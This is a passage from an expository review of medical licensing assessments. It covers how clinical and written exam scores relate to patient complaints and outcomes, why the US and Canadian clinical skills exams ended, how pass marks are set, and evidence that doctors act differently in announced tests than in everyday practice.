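The table shows how much the rate of retained complaints rose for each drop of two standard deviations in a score. That is roughly the gap between a doctor who outscores 84% of colleagues and one who outscores 16%. A value of 1 means no relation. The figures are adjusted for the doctor's sex, specialty, province and country of training.

| Score | All retained complaints | About communication | About quality of care |
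|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical exam: overall | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.06 |
| Clinical exam: communication | 1.38 | 1.43 | 1.38 |
| Clinical exam: data gathering | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Clinical exam: problem solving | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| Written exam: overall | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.54 |
| Written exam: multiple choice | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| Written exam: decision-making | 1.51 | 1.47 | 1.77 |

Communication was the only part of the clinical exam that clearly predicted complaints. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had 4.26 retained complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the top quarter. Scores for taking a history, examining the patient and solving the problem had no visible relation to complaints, even complaints about quality of care.

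The decision-making section of the written exam predicted complaints better than any part of the clinical exam, although the margins of error overlap. It had 36 to 40 short clinical problems, with questions only about the steps where a mistake could harm the patient.

The clinical exam still helped predict complaints after Tamblyn and colleagues accounted for the decision-making score. A communication score two standard deviations lower was associated with 32% more complaints, and scores in the bottom quarter accounted for a further 9.2% of all complaints. For complaints about quality of care, the improvement in prediction could have been due to chance. Communication scores also had little correlation with the written exam (0.14, or 0.23 after correction for unreliability), so a multiple-choice paper could not have replaced them.

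The low reliability of the communication score probably made its relationship with complaints look weaker than it was. If the exam had measured communication perfectly, the 38% increase in complaints in the table would have been roughly estimated at about 65%. Tamblyn and colleagues recommended assessing communication in 10 to 14 cases, which would raise the score's reliability to about 0.7 by the Spearman-Brown formula. The Medical Council of Canada, which ran the exam, had already added cases.

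Even so, the score was a poor way to pick out individual doctors. The bottom quarter received 236 of the 696 retained complaints, so about two-thirds concerned doctors who had scored higher. At least 72% of doctors in the bottom quarter had no retained complaints.

### Complaints as a measure of competence

A regulator retains a complaint only if someone is unhappy enough to write and the regulator agrees that they have a point, so the number of retained complaints depends on more than the doctor's competence. Quebec's doctors had about half as many retained complaints as Ontario's after adjustment, and surgeons had 2.4 times as many as medical specialists. Differences in competence almost certainly don't explain the whole gap between the provinces. Tamblyn and colleagues also counted years in practice rather than patients seen, which doesn't account for busier doctors having more chances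 to upset someone.

Just over half of the complaints concerned attitude or communication, and 29% concerned quality of care. About 10% led to counselling, training or discipline, and none led to an immediate loss of licence.

The study therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that doctors who communicate badly in the exam tend to attract more justified complaints. Communication matters to patients and is part of competence, but doctors who score well on it may be no better at diagnosis. A patient can tell when a doctor is condescending but usually can't tell when the doctor has missed an enlarged spleen. Complaints may therefore not reflect mistakes of that kind, so the results for data gathering are weak evidence against testing it.

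Complaints rose steadily as communication scores fell, with no sign of a threshold to suggest where to set the pass mark. The study did not test whether teaching doctors to communicate better reduces complaints.

### Prescribing, screening and deaths

The same team later compared exam scores with what doctors did for their patients, in *The Quebec-Ontario Follow-up Study* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2009), which the Medical Council of Canada funded. The communication score was significantly related to six of the 12 outcomes examined, and the data-gathering score was related to only one. Women whose doctors scored two standard deviations higher on communication were 28% more likely to have a screening mammogram. Among patients who had kept taking a new treatment for high blood pressure for two months, those with higher-scoring doctors were 20% less likely to stop in the next four.

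The count of six overstates the evidence, because in one of the relationships higher scores went with worse practice. Among male doctors, higher communication scores went with more antibiotics for viral infections, which antibiotics don't treat. The written exam was also related to six outcomes, including this use of antibiotics. With 12 outcomes and seven scores, a few significant results would turn up by chance.

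Larger studies have since linked doctors' exam scores to patient deaths, but they used written exams. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) covered 6,898 newly trained American hospital doctors and 455,120 hospital stays. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. About 3.5% of patients died in that time, so the difference is roughly one fewer death per 360 stays. A later study of more than 260,000 stays, summarised in ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025), found a similar pattern for a knowledge test that practising doctors take.

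Gray and colleagues also found that "milestones", the ratings residency programmes give trainees at work, were unrelated to deaths, readmissions or any other outcome in the study. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, a study of 9,340 doctors, those with the lowest ratings for professionalism and communication were only 1.2 times as likely to fall in the highest category for patient complaints in their first year of practice. Researchers often validate exams against workplace ratings, but these ratings may themselves be a poor guide to how doctors treat patients.

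### Simulated emergencies and workplace ratings

Workplace ratings are especially hard to use for emergencies. Dupre and Naik give the example of an anaesthetist who can neither pass a breathing tube nor get air into the patient by other means. A trainee may never face this emergency, and if it happens, a senior colleague will probably take over. A simulator lets examiners see the trainee in charge, but they have little real performance to compare it with because trainees so rarely manage the real emergency.

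Few researchers have directly compared doctors' scores in simulated emergencies with ratings of the same doctors at work. The closest evidence comes from the Ontario paramedic exam, where scores correlated with workplace ratings on the same scale but not with errors in patient records. Raters who use the same scale may also share an idea of what makes a good paramedic, so their ratings could agree even if that idea has little to do with avoiding errors.

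A weak correlation would be hard to interpret too. If a simulated emergency and a workplace rating measured exactly the same ability, with reliabilities of 0.15 and 0.5, their expected correlation would be only √(0.15 × 0.5), or about 0.27. With eight scenarios instead of one, it would be about 0.54. A weak correlation in a study with one or two scenarios per doctor therefore can't show that the simulation and the rating measure different abilities.

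Dupre and Naik would keep mannequins and virtual reality out of national certification exams, partly because scores may reflect how familiar a candidate is with the simulator. They prefer to use simulators within training programmes, where trainees can get to know the equipment and repeat a scenario.

### How the national clinical exams ended

American students had objected to Step 2 Clinical Skills almost since it began in 2004. The fee had reached $1,300, and students had to travel to one of six test sites, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges article *What the elimination of a major medical licensing exam*. In 2019, 95% of candidates from American and Canadian medical schools passed at the first attempt, so these candidates paid $26,000 in fees, before travel, for each one who failed. If most of those who failed passed on a second try, the cost of stopping one unfit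 doctor was many times higher.

In *The Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam* (2013), Lehman and Guercio called this a poor return on investment, and in 2016 students petitioned to end the exam for American graduates. KevinMD's *The case against the Step 2 Clinical Skills exam* (2019) cites a survey of 269 medical school deans, of whom 88% were concerned about the cost and 68% about the lack of feedback to candidates.

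Defenders of the exam replied that its value did not depend only on how many people failed. Toshi Uchida, who runs clinical skills teaching at Northwestern University, told AAMC that a compulsory exam had pushed schools to teach these skills. *Can We Increase the Value and Decrease the Cost of Clinical Skills* (2018) opposed abolishing the exam but agreed with the students that it needed more validity evidence, better feedback and lower costs.

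The high pass rate was a fair criticism of how the American exam reported its results. In Canada, only 6.7% of the doctors whom Tamblyn and colleagues followed had failed at the first attempt, but the extra complaints were spread across the quarter with the lowest communication scores, so most of the doctors in that quarter must have passed. The American exam reported only a pass or a fail, so residency programmes did not see the kind of detail that had predicted complaints in Canada.

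The pandemic halted Step 2 Clinical Skills, part of the national licensing programme (USMLE), in March 2020. Its sponsors first promised an "appreciably better" version within 12 to 18 months, then announced that they had no plans to bring it back (USMLE, 2021). They had considered an online exam, but it would have left out the physical examination and saved little money. In a USMLE podcast, David Johnson of the Federation of State Medical Boards said that the pandemic, the cost and perceptions of the exam's value had all contributed, and that no single factor was decisive.

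Canada tried to move its exam online. The Medical Council of Canada halted the spring sittings partway through on 31 May 2021, after technical faults on one day had kept at least half the candidates from finishing, the medical journal CMAJ (2021) reported. The council abandoned the exam in June. Critics had argued that training programmes now assessed the same skills continuously. Under the rules in the council's *The MCC ceases delivery of the MCCQE Part II* (2021), candidates for its qualification must pass the written exam and complete at least 12 months of postgraduate training, but they don't need to take a separate clinical exam.

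### Evidence since the exams ended

The best evidence on whether ending the American exam made a difference comes from foreign-trained doctors, who had needed to pass it to enter residency. *Validating ECFMG Certification Policy Changes Using ACGME Milestones*, a conference paper from April 2026, compared milestone ratings for 13,621 foreign-trained doctors who started internal medicine residencies between 2021 and 2023. After six months, those who had taken the exam and those who had qualified by newer routes had similar ratings for patient care and communication. Residents who had ever failed the exam scored slightly lower, by 0.10 for patient care and 0.08 for communication.

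This is some reassurance that the newer routes work, but it doesn't show that testing clinical skills is unnecessary. Doctors on those routes still had to meet other requirements, including a test of English and patient communication. The study also compared each resident with the average for their own programme, so it would not have detected a general decline in new residents' skills. And milestones are the same kind of rating that failed to predict deaths.

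American graduates now depend on their medical schools' own OSCEs, which vary in quality, according to AAFP's *Sponsors End USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills Exam*. Rachel Yudkowsky, who led the study of shorter checklists, warned in the AAMC article that schools are reluctant to fail their own students. Medical schools in Florida have formed *The Florida Clinical Skills Collaborative* to assess clinical skills jointly.

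Berg, Zavodnick and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between End-Of-Third-Year Objective Structured Clinical Examinations*, compared the OSCE scores of 139 students from Sidney Kimmel Medical College with ratings from their first year of internal medicine. Scores for the clinical encounter correlated at 0.28 with ratings of how well the trainees gathered information from patients. Communication scores were not significantly related to any of the four ratings, whereas in Canada communication was the part of the exam that predicted complaints. The two results may be compatible, since supervisors mostly hear trainees present cases, while patients hear how trainees talk to them.

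## How is the pass mark set, and what does it claim?

The Canadian data on complaints suggested no natural place for a pass mark, but an exam board has to put one somewhere. The pass mark, or cut score, turns a measurement into a decision, and a board can measure skill well and still set the mark in the wrong place. Cook and Hatala classify the pass mark under consequences in Messick's scheme and under the decision inference in Kane's.

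Some boards set the pass mark at a round number. Candidates for a medical licence in Korea need 60% overall on the written exam and at least 40% in each subject. *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* reports criticism that this rule is based on convention and has no measurement rationale. A fixed percentage also doesn't account for the exam's difficulty, since 60% on an easy exam may take less knowledge than 50% on a hard one.

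Other boards compare candidates with each other, for example by failing anyone more than one standard deviation below the average. *Standard setting* (George, Haque and Oyebode, 2006) applied that rule to 78 medical students in Birmingham, and 12 failed. When judges instead set the mark from the content of the questions, everyone passed. A relative rule fails somebody even when the whole group does well, and students could lower the mark by agreeing to do badly.

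George and colleagues also cite Kane's distinction between a standard and a passing score. The standard is the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable performance, and the passing score is the number on the test meant to represent it. A pass mark of 70 therefore claims both that a certain level of skill is good enough and that people with that level score about 70. The first claim is partly a value judgement, but evidence can test the second.

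### Angoff: picturing a borderline candidate

In the Angoff method, which dates from 1971, a panel of judges first agrees on what a borderline candidate is like. Each judge then estimates the chance that such a candidate would get each item right. The pass mark is the average of all the estimates. If the panel's average estimates for the items on a five-item checklist are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the pass mark is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%. In some versions, the judges discuss their estimates or see how real candidates did.

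A board can do this before anyone takes the exam, and it works however few candidates there are. Its weakness is that the judges have to imagine the borderline candidate. In Birmingham, seven judges produced a pass mark of 58% for a psychiatry paper. Three of them repeated the exercise six months later, and their new estimates correlated with their old ones at only 0.59 to 0.74.

Panels can also disagree with each other. *Variation in assessment and standard setting practices* describes a British study in which five medical schools used the Angoff method on the same six OSCE stations and set markedly different pass marks, so a student could have passed at one school and failed at another with the same performance.

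### Borderline regression: judging real candidates

In borderline regression, the examiner at each OSCE station fills in the checklist and separately rates the candidate's overall performance. After the exam, the organisers fit a straight line relating checklist scores to ratings, and the pass mark is the score on that line for a borderline rating. If the line is *score* = 20 + 10 × *rating* and borderline is 3.5 on a seven-point scale, the pass mark is 20 + 35, or 55. In the simpler borderline group method, the pass mark is the average score of only the candidates rated borderline.

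Examiners may find it easier to judge a person in front of them than an imaginary one, and the method needs no separate meeting. But it needs a lot of candidates. In the Irish surgical pilot by Toale and colleagues, each station's pass mark came from a line fitted to at most 13 points, one per trainee. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* notes that South African postgraduate exams use a version of Angoff because they often have few candidates.

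Inconsistent ratings also move the pass mark. Suppose that checklist scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and that a borderline rating is 1.5 standard deviations below the average rating. If ratings and scores correlate at 0.8, the pass mark is 70 − 0.8 × 1.5 × 10, or 58. If the examiners are less consistent and the correlation is 0.4, the line is flatter and the pass mark rises to 64, so more candidates fail even though nobody chose a stricter standard.

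### Contrasting groups: where two curves cross

In the contrasting-groups method, investigators test one group that should fail and one that should pass. They draw a bell curve for each group from its average and spread, and set the pass mark where the curves cross. Many simulator studies already compare novices with experts, so setting a pass mark this way takes little extra work, as Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi (2018) point out in *Contrasting groups’ standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*.

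Suppose novices average 60 and experts 80, and both groups have a standard deviation of 10. The two groups' score curves cross at 70, which is one standard deviation above the novices' average and one below the experts'. With the pass mark set there, about 16% of novices pass and 16% of experts fail.

Real results can look similar. In the thyroid ultrasound study *Validating the virtual*, novices averaged 41.9% and experts 81.9%. With the pass mark at 61.9%, where the two groups' curves crossed, five of the 21 novices passed and one of the eight experts failed. These error rates are probably too low, because the investigators had used the same 29 people to choose the nine of 64 simulator measures that best separated the groups.

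Small groups can produce strange pass marks. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a colonoscopy simulator on which ten experienced doctors' scores for one case varied so widely that seven fell below the crossing point. They recommend also reporting the error rates implied by the curves, which for this case included a 45% failure rate among experienced doctors. They accept that the curves are no more reliable than the small samples behind them.

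Investigators can also show how uncertain the crossing point is. *Development and validation of a theoretical test for ultrasound-guided biopsy competence* put the crossing point for its written test at 18.16 out of 21, with a plausible range of 17.60 to 18.91. The pass mark was 18, but 19 would have been about as easy to defend.

A more basic problem is that the calculation doesn't show whether a surgeon who scores at the crossing point is safe. The crossing point is only the score at which a candidate looks equally like a student and a consultant.

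### Base rates and the cost of each error

The crossing point gives the fewest errors only if competent and incompetent candidates are equally common, which is unlikely in an exam at the end of training. Suppose nine in ten candidates are competent and score like the experts in the example, while the rest score like the novices. At a score of *c*, the ratio of the competent group's curve to the incompetent group's is e^(0.2(*c* − 70)). Errors are fewest where nine times that ratio equals 1, which gives *c* = 70 − 5 ln 9, or about 59.

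That assumes both errors are equally bad. If passing an incompetent candidate is *k* times as bad as failing a competent one, the best cut is 70 + 5 ln(*k*/9). The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidates, of whom 900 are competent.

| Cost of passing an incompetent candidate, relative to failing a competent one | Best cut | Competent candidates who fail | Incompetent candidates who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
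| 1 | 59 | 16 | 54 |
| 3 | 64.5 | 55 | 33 |
| 9 | 70 | 143 | 16 |
| 20 | 74 | 247 | 8 |

A cut of 59 produces 70 errors, compared with 100 if everyone passed without a test, and it still passes more than half of the incompetent candidates. A cut of 74 fails nearly all of the incompetent candidates, but also more than a quarter of the competent ones.

A strict pass mark makes sense when a competent candidate who fails can practise for another afternoon and try again, because the mistake does little harm. The harm is serious if the candidate loses a job or a year of training.

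### Mastery and patient safety

Mastery learning depends on retakes being easy to arrange, because trainees practise until they reach a high standard and everyone is expected to reach it eventually. In a mastery version of the Angoff method, judges picture a trainee who is well prepared for the next stage instead of one who is barely competent. In the patient safety method, judges identify the items on which a mistake could endanger a patient and set a separate, usually higher, pass mark for them.

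Barsuk and colleagues compared these methods with traditional ones for setting the pass mark on a test of inserting a catheter into a large vein. According to the abstract reproduced by IVTeam, a website on intravenous care, both gave higher pass marks than the traditional methods.

*Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (Tappan, Freeland and colleagues, 2025) shows why a separate safety mark can matter. In the test it studied, physical therapy students help a standardized patient roll over and sit up in bed, and are scored on a 48-item checklist. Nine judges using the Angoff method set the pass mark at 67.8%, and all nine agreed that 14 of the items were essential for safety. A student could get all 14 wrong and still pass with 71% by doing everything else correctly.

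With the patient safety method, the same judges required 85% on the safety items, or at least 12 out of 14. Even this allows two errors, which may be more lenient than some of them wanted, since one comment at their meeting was that more than one safety error would show a student wasn't minimally competent.

### One exam, several pass marks

Tappan and colleagues applied the pass marks from four methods to the scores of 92 earlier students. They calculated the patient safety marks once from judges' estimates for whole categories of items and once from their estimates for single items.

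| Method | Pass mark | Students who would have passed |
|---|---|---|
| Angoff | 67.8% | 91 |
| Patient safety, from single items | 72.5% on safety items, 65.9% on the rest | 90 |
| Patient safety, from categories | 85.0% on safety items, 66.1% on the rest | 89 |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 66 |
| Borderline group | 86.1% | 56 |

The Angoff judges expected a borderline student to score about 68%, but the 12 students whom examiners rated borderline averaged 86%. Either the judges and examiners had different ideas of "borderline", or the judges underestimated how many items a weak student gets right. Past results might have corrected this, but Tappan and colleagues had not shown the judges any.

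They preferred the patient safety method, partly because examiners' overall verdicts seemed to depend on safety and partly because the high pass rate was practical. The second reason is weak evidence that the mark is right, since lowering the mark further would make it even more practical.

Other exams show similar disagreement. *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination* reports a one-day workshop at which a panel used several methods on the same written exam. Of 2,622 candidates, 37.0% would have failed under the Angoff method. Under the Hofstee method, in which judges state the lowest and highest pass marks and failure rates they would accept, 20.3% would have failed, or 438 fewer people.

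In *A collaborative comparison of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE) standard setting methods*, Malau-Aduli, Teague and colleagues (2017) compared borderline regression with Cohen's method at seven stations shared by ten Australian medical schools. Cohen's method sets the pass mark at 65% of the score that only the top 5% of students exceed. The two methods gave identical results at two stations. At another, 37% of students failed under borderline regression, 16 percentage points more than under Cohen's method.

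The pass mark also depends on who is on the panel. In *Ensuring Competency of Novice Laparoscopic Surgeons*, Thinggaard, Bjerrum and colleagues asked what score trainees should reach on a Danish test of basic keyhole surgery before operating on patients under supervision. Experienced surgeons using a version of Angoff set the mark at 311 points, and trainees set it at 386. The contrasting groups method gave 358, and the experts' own level of performance gave 474. Half of the experienced surgeons would have failed at 474, while all of them and a quarter of the novices would have passed at 311.

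### The pass mark for laparoscopic surgery

The pass mark for the manual part of the FLS exam was developed from a comparison of contrasting groups at McGill University. Fraser, Klassen and colleagues tested 165 people on the five tasks that FLS later adopted (*Evaluating laparoscopic skills, setting the pass/fail score for the MISTELS system*, 2003). They classed 83 medical students and residents in their first two years as "noncompetent", and 82 final-year residents, fellows and practising surgeons as "competent". Typical total scores were 189 for the noncompetent group and 372.5 for the competent group.

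Fried, Feldman and colleagues (2004), in *Proving the Value of Simulation in Laparoscopic Surgery*, report that a total score of 270, or 54 per task, gave the best balance of errors. At that pass mark, more than 80% of the competent group passed and more than 80% of the noncompetent group failed. Pass and fail results were each correct more than 80% of the time.

The last two figures hold only because the groups were almost equal in size. If nine in ten candidates were competent and the exam classified 80% of each group correctly, 180 competent and 80 incompetent candidates would fail out of every 1,000, so more than two-thirds of the failures would be mistakes. In practice, only 12% of candidates failed the whole exam in its early years, close to the 10% that its designers had aimed for. By setting that target, the designers were also judging the pass mark by how many people should fail.

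Practice may also have changed what the score means. In their validation studies, Fried and colleagues used only each person's first attempt, to exclude the effects of practice. But exam candidates can train on the same tasks, and SAGES's *Technical Skills Proficiency-Based Training Curriculum* (2019) tells residents to practise until they reach levels based on expert performance. Medical students in one of the McGill experiments needed an average of only 14 tries at peg transfer to match the average senior surgeon's first attempt.

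The SAGES committee responsible for the exam later reviewed 7,232 tests from 2008 to 2016 to see whether the scoring needed updating. *Trends in the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery® (FLS) certification exam* (2018) reports that manual scores had changed little and recommends keeping all five tasks. The highest manual scores came from residents in their first two years, a stage the McGill team had classed as noncompetent when it set the pass mark. Only 6.4% of the candidates were that junior, and they may have been unusually keen or well practised. Even so, the result makes it hard to read a pass as a sign that someone operates like a senior surgeon.

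The exam's sponsors now make a more modest claim. *A Joint Statement from SAGES and the ABS Advocating FLS Certification* (Seymour, Nepomnayshy and colleagues, 2025) describes the exam as preparation for taking part safely in operations, and says that it doesn't assess mastery. It recommends that residents pass by the end of their second year, although about half of those certified in 2023–24 were in their fourth or fifth. The more modest claim fits the evidence better, but under Kane's approach a new use needs its own argument for the pass mark, and the statement doesn't offer one.

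### Measurement error near the cut

Even a perfectly placed pass mark misclassifies some candidates who are close to it. The standard error of measurement, the typical gap between a candidate's score and the average they would get over many equivalent exams, equals the standard deviation of scores times √(1 − reliability). The review of FLS reported a consistency of 0.73 between the FLS manual tasks. If that is the reliability and the standard deviation is 10 points, the standard error is about 5.2 points.

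A candidate whose true level is 67 then has about a 28% chance of reaching a pass mark of 70 on any one attempt. The chance of passing at least once in three attempts is about 63%, assuming the candidate does not improve and the measurement errors are independent. A candidate whose true level is 73 has about a 28% chance of failing any one attempt.

As a precaution, examiners can raise the pass mark by one standard error, so that someone exactly at the standard would pass only about 16% of the time. In *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, a study of residents' OSCEs, this raised the borderline regression mark for senior residents from 53% to 56%. The higher mark protects patients but fails more competent candidates, so it makes sense only if passing an incompetent candidate is worse than failing a competent one. A longer exam reduces both errors but costs more to run.

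### Are pass marks arbitrary?

George and colleagues report that the educational researcher Gene Glass considered methods that rely on judges' arbitrary decisions fundamentally flawed. The studies above give his objection some support, because a student's result can depend on which method or panel the board chose.

Other specialists replied that a judgement can be careful and fair even if different people would have reached a different one. A speed limit of 50 is no more correct than one of 48, but one of 150 outside a school is clearly wrong. Robert Brennan, as quoted in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, saw little reason to expect different methods to agree. This is a good answer where the methods represent different standards, as in Denmark, where 474 points meant performing like an expert and 311 meant being just good enough to operate under supervision.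 But it doesn't explain why trainees and experienced surgeons using the same method differed by 75 points. A board can reduce that kind of disagreement with a larger, more varied panel, and it can publish how far the judges differed.

A board can also check a pass mark against candidates' later performance. *Passing a Technical Skills Examination in the First Year of Surgical Residency* (2017) applied pass marks from three methods to the scores of Toronto residents on an eight-station surgical exam. Under all three, residents who passed had median technical skill ratings of about 4.2 out of 5 in their second year, against 3.9 for those who failed. By the fourth year, the two groups' ratings differed clearly only under the contrasting-groups mark.

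These results support using the exam to find residents who need help, but they are weaker evidence for where to set the cut. If scores predict later ratings at all, people above almost any cut will tend to be rated better than people below it. To defend a particular cut, a board would need to show that people just above it perform acceptably and that people well below it often don't.

No such study can settle how much worse it is to pass an unsafe surgeon than to fail a safe one, but a board can work out what ratio its pass mark implies. In the worked example, a pass mark of 70 makes sense if passing an incompetent candidate is nine times as bad as failing a competent one, and a pass mark of 59 makes sense only if the two are equally bad. Patients and candidates can debate these ratios much more easily than a pass mark of 60% on its own.

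## Do people behave differently when they know it is a simulation?

Candidates know they are being marked, wherever the board sets the pass mark. A doctor who washes their hands in front of an examiner may not do so on a busy ward. Response-process evidence, which concerns whether candidates think and act during a test as its designers intended, is relevant to this problem.

Knowing about a test can change everyone's behaviour equally, or some people's more than others'. If every doctor does a third less at work than in the exam, the exam overstates the care that patients get but still identifies the best and worst doctors. If only some doctors do less at work, the exam also ranks doctors wrongly, and moving the pass mark won't fix the ranking.

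### The same doctors, in the exam and at work

The most direct check is to give the same doctors the same cases twice, once with the cases disguised as ordinary patients. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991) did this in the Dutch province of Limburg in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*. They distinguished competence, what a doctor is capable of doing, from what the doctor does in daily practice.

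Actors visited general practitioners as ordinary patients with a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, a painful shoulder, or diabetes that needed a check-up. The doctors had agreed to such visits at least a year earlier, and the researchers had asked them to report anyone they suspected, but they detected no actors in 156 visits. Five months later, 34 of the doctors saw the same four cases at the medical school, played by actors they hadn't met. This time they knew it was a test, had no time limit, and were told to do their best.

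The actors recorded what each doctor did. National guidelines classed some actions as obligatory and others as optional, and the team counted anything else as superfluous.

| Average across the four cases | In practice | In the exam | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (maximum 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 | 0.00 |
| Optional actions (maximum 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 | 0.26 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 | 0.05 |
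| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 | −0.04 |
| Total time, in minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 | 0.49 |

The doctors did about 50% more in the exam than in practice, and about two-fifths of the extra actions were unnecessary. A more serious problem for an exam board is that doctors who did more in the exam did not tend to do more in practice. With 34 doctors, the true correlation between exam and practice for all actions could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.37 to 0.30. Luck with particular cases is unlikely to explain the low correlation, because each doctor faced the same cases both times.

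Rethans and colleagues found one score that seemed to carry over from the exam to practice. It measured efficiency as the share of a doctor's actions that were obligatory, divided by the length of the consultations, and it correlated at 0.45 between the two settings. They concluded that exams can predict practice if examiners take efficiency and time into account.

That conclusion overrates the exam. The share of obligatory actions hardly varied between doctors in the exam, with a standard deviation of 0.04 around an average of 0.60, while the standard deviation of consultation time was about 30% of the average. The efficiency score therefore mostly measures speed, and time alone correlated slightly better, at 0.49. The study shows that doctors' speed is consistent, but it provides little evidence about whether they are good doctors.

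The gap also has causes other than the doctors' knowledge that they were being tested. During the exam, they had no patients waiting and averaged 14 minutes per case, compared with just under 10 in practice. In practice, they carried out only 34% of the obligatory actions for the diabetes case, but they explained that they would normally spread these over several appointments. Rethans and colleagues suggested repeating the exam under time pressure, which would help separate the effect of having more time from the effect of knowing it was a test.

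### What doctors know and what they do

Researchers in India and China have found similar gaps with tuberculosis. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes the usual method. An actor visits a doctor incognito and reports two or three weeks of cough and fever. Later, a survey team visits openly, one member plays a patient with the same illness, and the team records how the doctor says they would handle the case. The difference between what the doctor did and what they said they would do is called the know-do gap, after work by Das and colleagues.

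In Delhi, the share of doctors choosing a chest X-ray or a sputum test was 62 percentage points higher in the open exercise than with the incognito patient, according to *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that village and township doctors managed 81% of cases correctly in the open exercise and about 36% with incognito patients. They were also less likely to prescribe antibiotics in the exercise.

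These doctors mostly knew what to do, so more teaching would probably not have closed the gap. *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, a study of angina and diabetes care in rural China, lists poor incentives as another possible cause. A doctor loses nothing by recommending an X-ray to an imaginary patient, but a real patient may object to the price or go elsewhere.

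The tuberculosis figures show that an announced test overstates the average standard of care. An exam board needs to know whether the doctors who did best in the exercise also did best with the incognito patient, and these averages don't show that.

Studies that use different cases in the two settings are harder to interpret. In *The know-do gap in sick child care in Ethiopia*, the test case was a child with a worsening fever, but the investigators watched health workers treat children with many different symptoms, at an average of three visits each. The difference in cases could explain some of the gap between test and practice. The health workers may also have tried harder because they were being watched, which would make the gap look too small.

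Incognito patients avoid both problems, but actors can't fake conditions such as a ruptured spleen. They can fake a somewhat wider range by telephone. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, actors pretending to be ill called Dutch out-of-hours medical centres from home in the evening. Neither method can test how clinicians treat a patient who arrives by ambulance.

### The trauma triage simulation

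Investigators can compare decisions made in simulated emergencies with hospital records, as Deepika Mohan and colleagues did in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*. Their online simulation imitates the emergency department of a hospital without a specialist trauma unit, where doctors must decide which injured patients to transfer to a trauma centre. Between 30% and 70% of severely injured patients who first arrive at such hospitals are never transferred, partly because doctors misjudge them.

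Each doctor had 45 minutes to deal with up to 36 patients, of whom 13 had severe injuries, 13 had minor ones and 10 had other problems. Vital signs changed every ten seconds, and patients who needed treatment could die without it. Of the 180 doctors invited, 45 used the simulation, and 38 of those had accessible records of their real patients, going back to January 2021.

Mohan and colleagues split each doctor's decisions into two measures using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements made under uncertainty. Sensitivity is how well the doctor tells severe injuries from minor ones. The threshold is how serious an injury has to look before the doctor transfers the patient. If a doctor transfers a share *h* of severely injured patients and a share *f* of those with minor injuries, then

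- sensitivity = ln(*h*/(1 − *h*)) − ln(*f*/(1 − *f*))
- threshold = −ln(*f*/(1 − *f*))

The same skill can produce very different behaviour. A doctor with a sensitivity of 2 and a threshold for transfer of 0.5 transfers 82% of severely injured patients and 38% of those with minor injuries. If the threshold rises to 3.4, the same doctor transfers 20% and 3%. The actual results were similar.

| | In the simulation | In practice |
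|---|---|---|
| Severely injured patients transferred | 84% | about 2 of 9 a year |
| Patients with minor injuries transferred | 37% | about 15 of 579 a year |
| Median sensitivity | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Median threshold | 0.5 | 3.4 |

In the simulation, the doctors as a group could tell severe from minor injuries about as well as they did at work, but they were much more willing to transfer patients.

It is less clear whether the doctors who ranked higher in the simulation also ranked higher in practice. Among those who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, sensitivity in the simulation correlated at 0.46 with sensitivity in practice (plausible range 0.07 to 0.76). Among doctors who saw fewer, the correlation was −0.26, but the range was so wide (−0.87 to 0.50) that this estimate is almost uninformative. For thresholds, the correlation across all 38 doctors was 0.22 (−0.12 to 0.51).

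The study is a reason to test in a larger sample whether ability carries over from simulation to practice and willingness doesn't, but it does not establish this. The correlation of 0.46 comes from a subgroup, although the team had planned to examine it, and sensitivity did not correlate across all 38 doctors either. The range for thresholds also includes 0.46. Mohan and colleagues had aimed for 64 participants.

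Noise in the hospital records could explain why sensitivity correlated only among the busier doctors. A doctor who sees nine severely injured patients a year has about 34 on record. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce about half of the variation in measured sensitivity among such doctors. Mohan and colleagues also suggest that the simulation may not capture how doctors with few trauma patients make decisions.

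### Why the doctors transferred more patients in the simulation

The doctors may have transferred more patients because they knew that was the approved answer. They had all taken a standard course in trauma care, and nobody had to find a bed or an ambulance for a simulated patient.

Other explanations are possible even if doctors weren't performing for an audience. Half of the injured patients in the simulation had severe injuries, compared with about 1 in 65 in practice. A sensible doctor needs stronger signs before suspecting something rare, so thresholds should be higher at work even if doctors use the same judgment in both settings. This would raise every doctor's threshold without necessarily changing how doctors rank against each other. Local conditions could change the ranking, because one doctor may work an hour from the nearest trauma centre and another ten minutes away.

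The simulation also made decisions easier than they usually are. An earlier version offered about 250 tests and treatments, but the team cut these to 25 so that doctors would respond faster and supply more data. Mohan and colleagues suspect that the added ease made the measurements less accurate. The records have a weakness too, because software worked out how severe each injury was from diagnosis codes, which the doctor didn't have when deciding.

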